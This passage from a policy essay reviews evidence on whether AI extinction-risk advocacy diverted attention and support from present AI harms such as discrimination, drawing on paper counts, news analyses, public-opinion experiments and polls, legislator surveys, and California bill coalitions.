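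These grants count against the idea that fear of extinction deprived the critics of money. They are a weak test of whether the two camps compete for funding, though, because the camps have largely separate donors, and Ford and MacArthur were never likely to spend this money on research on rogue AI. Some of the new money may even have come from foundations that were reacting to the safety side's success and wanted other voices in the debate. In that case, the critics gained funding because they were losing influence, and their growing budgets would be a poor measure of their influence in Washington.

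### What researchers publish

The largest count of research is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of Data & Society. The paper argues from the ethics critics' side and starts from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's view that the modern West treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were humanity in general. Silva and Oduro reasoned that if AI safety has inherited that habit, it will count threats to everyone as catastrophes and harms to Black people as mere bias. They wrote down three predictions, along with the results that would contradict each, and tested them on 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025.

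An AI model from DeepSeek used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second model then rechecked the safety and ethics papers and removed those that mentioned those concerns only in passing. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
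| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, and the turning point came between 2023 and 2024. Silva and Oduro describe safety as a field that has come to dominate. But between 2020 and 2025 the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and their share of all papers rose. Even the share of papers focused on race rose a little.

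Comparing only the first and last years could hide a peak in between. Silva and Oduro report that the share of ethics papers at the seven conferences outside the ethics field fell to 4.2 percent in 2025. Their totals imply an average of about 4.1 percent at those conferences over the previous five years, so the fall was from a temporary high. Across all ten conferences, ethics papers averaged 6.1 percent from 2020 to 2024 and made up 6.0 percent in 2025.

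The share of papers that safety gained therefore came almost entirely from areas of machine learning other than ethics. In 2020, 95 percent of papers were about neither safety nor ethics, and by 2025 that had fallen to 88 percent. This roughly fits Baumgartner and Jones's work on nuclear power, which suggests that controversy increases total attention to a technology's risks. A critic can still reply that ethics should have grown faster. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots in these years, which gave researchers far more discrimination and privacy loss to study, yet ethics' share of papers barely changed. The counts can't rule out that some young researchers who would have joined ethics went into safety, where there were more jobs.

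Most "safety" research at these conferences has little to do with extinction. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72 percent of the safety papers. Only 28 papers in six years, or 1.3 percent, dealt with controlling untrustworthy models, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva and Oduro did not count reports or preprints, where companies and nonprofits publish much of their work on those subjects. Still, much of the growth looks like academics studying a popular new product, and it would be hard to credit or blame a few donors for it.

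### How much of the gap the definitions create

In the study, 11 percent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities, and eight mention race, six of them only as a feature of a dataset.

Much of this follows from how the papers were sorted. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to only one class. They defined ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, with discrimination as the first example, and they classed studies of social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a frontier safety problem. A study finding that a chatbot's safety training makes it refuse more requests written in African American English would concern both fields, but it would normally be classed as ethics, leaving one fewer paper on race in the safety class.

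The 11 percent figure has a similar problem. An abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper on stopping a model from helping terrorists spread a disease could be counted as not mentioning harm to anyone. The ethics class is defined as research on harm to people, so most of its abstracts would be expected to mention such harm.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the finding that race research falls under ethics is "partly true by construction", and they offer three measures meant to avoid the problem. The first, how often safety papers mention race, doesn't avoid it, because the sorting had already moved most such papers out of the safety class. The second is the vocabulary each abstract uses. Of 254 papers focused on race, the model classified 245 as describing the harm in the language of ethics and only three in the language of safety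 or of both. This measure is more informative, although the model had access to each paper's class when it classified the wording. The third is where the papers appeared. Three ethics conferences accepted 2.5 percent of all papers but 55 percent of those on race, while the four big machine learning conferences accepted 76.5 percent of all papers but 12 percent of those on race.

One finding holds up fairly well against these objections. Several papers report that tools intended to make AI safer, such as filters for toxic language, work less well for speakers of African American English or are biased against them. Safety researchers have good reason to study this, because a safety measure is causing a present harm. But the authors presented the work as ethics, and none of the 91 safety papers on testing for harmful or unfair outputs gave race a substantial role. Some of those authors may have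 just preferred the ethics label. Even so, a government institute that hired only people who publish in the safety literature could miss the problem.

The two fields also accept different kinds of evidence. Nearly 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated scores, about 1 percent use data from human participants, and 0.4 percent audit a system. For ethics papers, the figures are 69, 10 and 5 percent. This supports Domino and Weedon's complaint that safety specialists treat risk as a property of the model, though most ethics papers rely on automated scores too.

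Other features of the study make its exact numbers uncertain. The models processed only titles and abstracts, so they missed any discussion of race further in. One of the two researchers judged 131 cases where the DeepSeek model and another company's model gave different labels, and agreed with the study's labels in 96 of them. The step that removed papers with only a passing interest in safety or ethics was the least reliable. These problems are unlikely to reverse a rise from 34 papers to 1,282, but slightly different rules could easily eliminate safety's lead of 69 papers over ethics in 2025.

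### Who writes with whom

The counts depend heavily on what is classed as safety research. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 12 conferences, most of which Silva and Oduro also covered, for papers matching lists of safety and ethics keywords, and had an AI model check the results. They used a broader definition of safety that included robustness to errors and all work on explaining models, and found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two. Silva and Oduro compared the two datasets and found that, of the papers in both that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, they had classed only 27 percent the same way. The two teams mostly agreed on what counts as ethics.

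Roytburg and Miller mainly studied collaboration. They built a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, and found that 83.1 percent of the links joined people in the same category. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected within five links, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the category labels at random. The two fields are therefore further apart than they would be by chance.

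The numbers don't fully support their stronger language about a "schism". Among researchers with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had a mixed record, more than had a pure safety or pure ethics record. The overall figure of 83.1 percent is higher than the figures for both safety researchers (73.5 percent) and ethics researchers (68.2 percent), so it must have been calculated differently.

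Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between safety and ethics depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the share was still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of the dependence therefore comes from how scientists collaborate in general, with a few prolific authors connecting everyone else, and only a small part from a split between the fields.

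A gap between two fields can leave a minister with one-sided advice even if nobody tries to exclude the other side, because governments recruit through people they already know. When Ian Hogarth built Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce from frontier researchers and their contacts, few of those contacts would have worked closely with people who study discrimination. This bears on an earlier step in the critics' argument, but the gap is not evidence that one field took anything from the other.

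### An older picture of safety research

Defenders of AI safety sometimes answer that their field was never mainly about extinction, and the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh gives them some support. They searched academic databases in November 2023, added papers by following references from 11 influential works, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383. They then sorted these into eight groups by the kind of risk each paper addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, while the smallest, on undesirable behavior, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

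The search terms help explain that order. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords contained forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". A paper on making a classifier robust to mislabeled photographs would qualify, even if the statistician who wrote it did not consider it AI safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review also left out most research that had not been peer-reviewed, and the web forums where much of the debate about existential risk takes place.

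The review's date matters just as much, because it describes the field just before most of its growth. Silva and Oduro count 160 safety papers accepted by the ten conferences in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. The review is still useful evidence against the claim that safety research had always been about extinction. It can't show what officials had in mind when they set up "safety" institutes that same month, and by then the word had a narrower meaning in politics than in engineering.

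### What the news covered

News coverage bears more directly on government than conference papers do, because politicians follow the news and respond to it. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The share containing language about danger, crime or deception rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, or from about 50 such articles a month to about 377.

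To see what the danger was, two people independently read 400 sentences that contained such language. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two-thirds of those from after. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, which are present harms. References to unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 percent of the sentences. Some of those may have reflected fear of extinction, but a phrase like "the risks of AI" could refer to any kind of harm. The collection ends on May 31, 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so it misses most of the coverage that critics complained about.

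Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) cover a longer period in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 16,312 articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. Economic risks appeared in 25.3 percent of the articles, privacy in 13.6 percent, discrimination and bias in 13.0 percent, and existential risk in 7.2 percent. An article could count toward several categories.

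Reporters thus wrote about discrimination nearly twice as often as about existential risk, even in a period that included the pause letter, the extinction statement and Bletchley. But in a test on 1,060 descriptions of harm, the classifier put nearly 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. The researchers also could not collect articles behind paywalls, so the count misses some of the newspapers that officials and their staff are most likely to read. And a total for the whole period can't show whether coverage of discrimination slowed when coverage of extinction rose sharply.

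Counts of "discrimination" stories also combine different complaints, not all of them shared by the ethics critics. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined 7,893 articles from American outlets and grouped the outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-leaning ones. Many of the right-leaning outlets' stories were complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founders as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of color and about the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when facial recognition wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect.

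In a simple count, all of these would register as attention to the same present harm, even though they lead to very different policies. When NIST turned to "ideological bias" in 2025, it followed the conservative version.

### Where these counts and government policy part ways

Attention outside government sometimes resembles what officials write about. Discrimination came up roughly twice as often as rogue AI in both the federal documents that Hung and colleagues counted and the international news sample. The comparison is loose because the news articles were all about harm and many of the documents were not.

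But the charge against placed staff concerns a few offices, and these counts are too broad to reveal a change there. If a fellow persuaded one senator to drop a section on hiring software, for example, the counts would not show it. Public interest can also rise when officials stop listening, because people often search for a subject, donate to it or write about it when they worry that their government is ignoring it.

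In 2025, researchers published more ethics papers at the ten conferences than in any of the five previous years, and foundations pledged $500 million. In the same year, the American and British governments both scaled back their commitments on algorithmic discrimination. Anyone who had used papers or grants to estimate either government's agenda would have got the direction of change wrong.

The mismatch is reversed for catastrophic risk. In six years of conference proceedings, Silva and Oduro found 11 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities and one on biological risk. Meanwhile, the American and British governments had set up institutes to test models for those dangers.

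## Evidence from experiments and polls on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading extinction warnings makes people take AI's present harms less seriously, and found no consistent evidence that it does. Because the researchers decided who read the warnings, their experiment could separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, which counts of searches and news stories cannot do.

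### The three Zurich experiments

The two political scientists, both at the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

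In each study, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in tone from affecting the results.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it ("capability"). In Study 2, they judged whether the problem would happen within ten years ("likelihood") and how significant it would be if it did ("impact"). Study 3 used all three measures.

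The table shows how reading the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so the last column gives P-values adjusted for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
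|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Existential risk, capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risk, capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Present harms, capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Present harms, capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms, likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
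| Present harms, likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms, impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms, impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are also increases, including the only one that is significant after adjustment.

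The exception is the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. If that fall was real, it was larger than the rise in concern about existential risk, which was measured on a scale of the same length. Study 3, which had more participants, did not reproduce the fall. Its P-value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly -0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The studies may differ by chance, but half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, a more careful claim than the one in their title.

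In Study 3, all four groups rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi described respondents as "much more worried" about present risks. That goes slightly beyond the ratings, because someone can think extinction is unlikely and still worry about it more than about biased software.

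### What the experiments leave open

The results make it unlikely that people who read a story about extinction immediately take bias or job loss less seriously. But few of the critics' claims depended on such an effect. Joy Buolamwini, for instance, wrote about resources and legislative attention. A senator can remain just as concerned about hiring software and still hold the next hearing on rogue AI.

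The participants could also rate every problem highly because they scored each one separately, while a committee with limited hearing time has to choose among problems. In some of the studies, the researchers did ask people to rank risks, which is closer to that choice, but their published test of distraction uses the separate ratings.

Another difficulty is that the control group read nothing, so comparing it with the existential-risk group measures the effect of adding a story about extinction. In a newspaper, that story may replace one about a wrongful arrest, and readers who never see the arrest story cannot become concerned about it. Comparing the existential-risk group with the group that read about present harms would be a better test of this displacement.

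Most participants had also probably seen extinction warnings before. The studies took place about a year after the pause letter and the extinction statement, so they measured the effect of five more headlines after months of such coverage. If that coverage had already changed how people saw present harms, it would have done so in every group, including the control group.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions, funding or regulation. Hoes was also cautious, saying in the university's announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

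Some evidence suggests that present harms are a better subject than extinction for alarming the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for emphasizing nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. An advocate who mainly fears extinction might therefore have a tactical reason to talk about present harms, although what persuades the public may not persuade a senator in a private briefing.

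### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers have studied the same question for much longer. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Early support came from the 2008 recession, which seemed to reduce public concern about climate change.

COVID-19 was a much harsher test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly, and the average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. With Britain still under fairly strict lockdown, 55 percent considered climate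 change the bigger future threat to the world, against 33 percent for COVID-19.

But people talked about the climate much less. The same researchers analyzed about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064 percent in the following months. The number of such tweets very probably fell too, since total tweeting would have had to more than double to keep it steady.

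*Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) also found a split between worry and attention. In the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as worry about COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. The paper concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing of climate content on American Facebook dropped by 80 percent in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires, and then fell again.

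Interpretations of these results differ. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* links higher COVID-19 cases and deaths to fewer climate tweets and treats this as support for the original hypothesis, but a fall in tweets is better evidence about attention than about worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed and mentions work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

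This research suggests that public concern about AI discrimination or surveillance would probably persist despite warnings about extinction, as it did in the Zurich experiments. It gives more support to the critics' claim that such warnings divert attention. If officials behave like Twitter users, they could stop discussing a problem they still consider serious, and asking how much they worry about it would not reveal the change.

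The comparison with COVID-19 may overstate that danger, though. The pandemic was a separate problem from climate change and disrupted nearly everyone's life, while a single news story about AI can mention both kinds of harm. But the British researchers suspected that worry about the climate held up partly because people had known about the problem for a long time. Far fewer people have had years to form a view on benefit fraud software, so public concern about it may be easier to shift.

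### Polls that repeat the same questions

If worry about human survival pushed out worry about present harms, polls should show the first rising as the second fell. A fair test would ask similar samples the same questions about both at different times. Our World in Data (2026) says recurring surveys of this quality on AI are rare. Most polls meet only some of these requirements.

The closest match is a pair of polls of American adults from March and June 2025, which YouGov (2025) compared. The first row includes people who were very or somewhat concerned, and the other rows include only those who were very concerned.

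| Possible effect of AI | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the human race | 37% | 43% |
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 58% | 63% |
| More dependence on technology | 45% | 50% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% |

All five rose together, which is the opposite of what a finite pool of worry would produce. But the June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, which makes the margin on a change between two such polls nearly 6, and no single rise in the table clearly exceeds that. A slightly more anxious sample in June would also have raised every row, so the five rises are not independent evidence. The comparison covered only three months and did not include discrimination, surveillance or wrongful denial of benefits.

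The share of American workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry moved the other way, falling from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025. The dates don't match those in the table, so this is weak evidence that fear of extinction caused the drop. The share worried about losing their own job or hours to AI stayed at 34 or 35 percent between July 2023 and June 2025.

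Worry about jobs then rose. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In the same poll, 30 percent of workers were very or somewhat concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, compared with 21 percent in 2025 and 24 percent in 2023. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults were especially skeptical about its effect on jobs.

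Fear of extinction grew over a similar period, but mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. This difference could help test whether people have a finite pool of worry. If they do, liberals' concern about present harms should have fallen relative to conservatives'. No published series seems to cover both groups' concern about discrimination or surveillance over those years, so nobody can run this test yet.

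Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest record of general concern. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and was again 52 percent in 2026. The lack of change since 2023 does not show that other worries about AI declined as fear of extinction grew, because the question asks people only to weigh concern against excitement. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become much more worried about every risk without changing their answer.

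The public can also be very afraid for human survival and still fear ordinary misuse of AI more. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73 percent said they were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. There seems to be no earlier poll with the same survival question for comparison.

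The polls therefore show no clear sign that concern about present harms fell as fear of extinction grew. They provide good evidence about jobs and some about deepfakes, but almost none about the harms that ethics critics study most, such as biased decisions about credit, policing and benefits.

### Studies of legislators and local officials

Public opinion affects government only indirectly, so evidence from officials would be more useful. The largest experiment on officials took place in late 2021, before the dispute began. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how researchers emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI. Some legislators received a story, others received factual information, and a control group received only background on the think tank that sent the email. The researchers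 then recorded who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar.

Stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the control group, about as much as expert information did. A message about ethics, such as one on the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, did as well as one about economic competition with China. None of the messages concerned extinction. The result suggests that a present harm can interest legislators about as much as a rival subject, at least long enough for them to click. It also gives some support to the critics' concern about access, because if legislators respond about equally to very different accounts of AI, it matters a great deal who gets to brief them.

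*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a much smaller follow-up survey, answered by 129 state legislators, about 2 percent of those invited. Asked to choose between two statements, 73 percent of respondents, and 70 percent of the Republicans among them, agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. Because so few responded, the sample probably overrepresents legislators already interested in AI.

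Jacobson and colleagues also describe a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required proof that software used to assess defendants before trial was free from bias. A representative of the state's criminal defense attorneys objected that algorithmic bias was only "a theoretical potential problem", while the bail system was already unfair to people without money. Legislators removed the requirement and kept a rule on transparency, which then passed unanimously. Opponents had used a version of the distraction argument against a cause that ethics critics support, more than three years before ChatGPT. Across four case studies of state legislation, the researchers found that racial bias tended to split legislators by party, while transparency did not. Protections against bias could therefore be weakened even when catastrophic risk was not competing for attention.

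*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in May and June 2023, around the time of the extinction statement. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, but expectations about specific effects did not change significantly. In the two samples combined, 83 percent expected more surveillance, 69 percent expected more misinformation, and 52 percent supported bias audits of hiring software.

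This is mild evidence against displacement among officials, because their concern about surveillance persisted during the most intense months of alarm. But the survey had no question about extinction, and each official answered only some of the questions, so the researchers could have missed a modest change. Most of the officials also thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, paid for the data collection.

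Hatz and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They asked a randomly chosen group of officials to think about children born in their community who might still be alive in 2100, then asked all the officials whether AI's effect on the country up to that year would be good or bad. The prompt made no significant difference to the answers. It did not mention catastrophe, so the result is little evidence of how officials respond to a warning.

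British evidence is even thinner. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 percent of members of Parliament felt optimistic about AI and only 23 percent felt they understood its implications for society. Legislators who understand little about a subject may depend heavily on their advisers, but the published findings do not compare MPs' concern about different risks.

### An experiment on officials' priorities

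No published experiment seems to have tested how extinction warnings affect the priorities of legislators, their staff or civil servants. A study could randomly offer state legislative offices a briefing on catastrophic risk, present harms, both, or an unrelated subject such as broadband. Each office would then have to choose just one follow-up briefing from a list of topics. Over the next legislative session, researchers would record the bills each legislator sponsored and the questions they asked at hearings.

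Counting what offices do would also avoid the problem of low response rates. To reliably detect a modest difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups, a survey would need about 175 people in each group, or 700 in all. If only 2 percent answered, as in the state legislators' survey, researchers would have to invite 35,000 people, nearly five times the number of state legislators in the country.

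However, a fellow stays in an office for a year, far longer than an hour-long briefing. Testing the charge against placed staff would require a lottery. If more offices wanted AI fellows than a program such as Horizon could supply, it could choose among them at random, and researchers could compare the bills and hearings of the offices that won with those of the offices that lost. This would answer the objection that offices already worried about catastrophe are more likely to ask for a fellow. Horizon would have to give up some of the mutual choice in its current matching. With only 20 offices in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so researchers would need to combine several years of fellows.

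## Evidence from how the two camps treat each other's proposals

If catastrophic risk and present harms compete for the same political attention, advocates for one are likely to oppose, ignore or bargain away the other's bills. The camps are more likely to campaign together if work on one helps the other. A shared campaign is ambiguous evidence, though, because two groups can unite against a common opponent and still compete for a senator's time. The effort behind the support also matters, since any group can add its name to a list, but sponsoring a bill takes months of staff time.

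### The 2023 briefing on Capitol Hill

On September 28, 2023, about two weeks before Politico published its investigation of the funded fellows, civil rights advocates briefed Congress on AI with Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. *A Briefing on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Rights*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, describes an audience of lawmakers, congressional staff, academics and people affected by AI. Speakers explained how bias enters AI systems and what Congress could do about it. The organizers included the consumer group Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* presented the event as part of a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network.

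"Counterweight" was Politico's word. In their remarks, as published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the speakers don't mention extinction or effective altruism. Damon Hewitt, the committee's president, asked Congress to treat civil rights as "a core issue, not a sideshow", but he didn't say which issues he feared would take priority. Joy Buolamwini spoke of both current and emerging harms.

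According to Politico's paraphrase, Deborah Raji thought the safety network's money, influence and zeal left this loose alliance outmatched. She said the other side was "much more coordinated".

Her side had plenty of organizations. Less than three weeks after the briefing, 87 rights groups asked Congress to focus on AI's current effects and to consult the communities it affects, as Human Rights Watch announced in *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights* (2023). But signing a statement does not give a group the daily access that a fellow has. The groups did not oppose a particular safety proposal on either occasion, so state bills are a better test of how the camps treat each other.

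### Who backed which bill in California

California's legislative committees publish lists of the organizations that support or oppose each bill. In 2024 and 2025, legislators considered bills on frontier models in the same sessions as bills on automated decision software. The frontier-model bills included SB 1047 and SB 53, both by Senator Scott Wiener. The bills on decision software included Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 and AB 1018, on discrimination, and SB 7, a union-sponsored bill on employers' use of the software.

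| Bill | Safety groups | Labor, privacy and civil liberties groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (frontier models, 2024) | Co-sponsored and supported it | A large union supported it; two digital rights groups asked for changes | Passed, then vetoed |
| AB 2930 (discrimination, 2024) | Took no listed position | Mostly supported it; two opposed it | Shelved |
| SB 53 (frontier models, 2025) | Co-sponsored and supported it | Several supported it; none opposed it | Became law |
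| AB 1018 (discrimination, 2025–26) | Took no listed position | Sponsored and supported it | Shelved, then died |
| SB 7 (worker protection, 2025) | Took no listed position | Sponsored and supported it | Passed, then vetoed |

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Economic Security's director, Teri Olle, said in a California Senate press release that it was time to hold large technology companies accountable for their influence and power. She did not argue for the bill by warning of extinction. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, encouraged such support, telling KQED that people didn't need to find killer-robot scenarios plausible to back the bill.

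The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* lists 39 supporters, mostly AI safety groups and small technology firms. The California council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation also supported the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which campaign against surveillance, said they would support the bill if Wiener amended it. All the listed opponents represented business.

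Labor's support grew the following year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the state labor federation and an ironworkers' council as supporters, along with the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Anthropic. Oakland Privacy had moved to full support, and TechEquity Action, which works on technology's effects on workers and tenants, had joined. The nine groups that opposed the bill or demanded changes again came from business. If the ethics critics' allies had seen frontier legislation as a threat to their own, some of them should have been among those nine.

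The safety side did not reciprocate this support. The California Legislature's *AB 1018* lists 57 supporters, none of which works mainly on catastrophic risk. Seven of them had also backed SB 53: SEIU California, the labor federation, TechEquity Action, Economic Security California Action, Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy and Tech Oversight. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists no catastrophic-risk group among SB 7's supporters either.

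This silence may mean little. No safety group opposed AB 1018 or SB 7, and most groups that work on fairness also stayed out of the other camp's bill. The Greenlining Institute, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, for example, supported AB 1018 but do not appear among SB 53's supporters. By a rough count, 16 of SB 53's supporters work mainly on catastrophic risk. If each had been as likely to back AB 1018 as AB 1018's supporters were to back SB 53 (7 in 57), about two would have done so on average, and there would still have been a 12 percent chance that none did. Small numbers could therefore explain the absence. Still, registering support takes very little effort, and critics can fairly ask why no safety group did it for a bill that needed supporters.

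The present-harms side was also divided. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)*, opponents of that bill included ACLU California Action, EFF, Google, and the health insurer and hospital chain Kaiser Permanente. EFF was therefore friendlier to the frontier bill than to the discrimination bill that summer. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which had hosted a fellow from Horizon's first class, supported AB 2930 and later SB 7. This is weak evidence about fellows in government, but it shows that an organization can host a fellow and keep pressing for rules on present harms.

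### Whether lawmakers traded one bill for the other

California also offers the closest thing to a visible trade between the two camps' bills. The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and on August 31 the Senate moved AB 2930 to its inactive file, where bills wait without a vote, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024). Something similar happened a year later. On September 12, 2025, the Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, and Bauer-Kahan announced that AB 1018 would have to wait until 2026.

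The legislative database BillTrack50 shows that AB 1018 went to the inactive file the next day at the request of Wiener, who wrote SB 53. A senator has to handle an Assembly bill on the Senate floor and normally makes such a request on the author's behalf, as Thomas Umberg did for AB 2930. Bauer-Kahan was hardly the victim of a rival's bill, since she had already announced the delay herself and had chaired the Assembly committee that passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0.

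There is also unusually good evidence of who wanted AB 1018 weakened, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists many of the concessions next to the objections that prompted them. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to letting people opt out of automated decisions, and Bauer-Kahan removed that right. The coalition also objected to independent audits, so she postponed them until 2030 for developers and dropped them for the companies that use the software. Financial firms won an exemption from some of the developers' duties.

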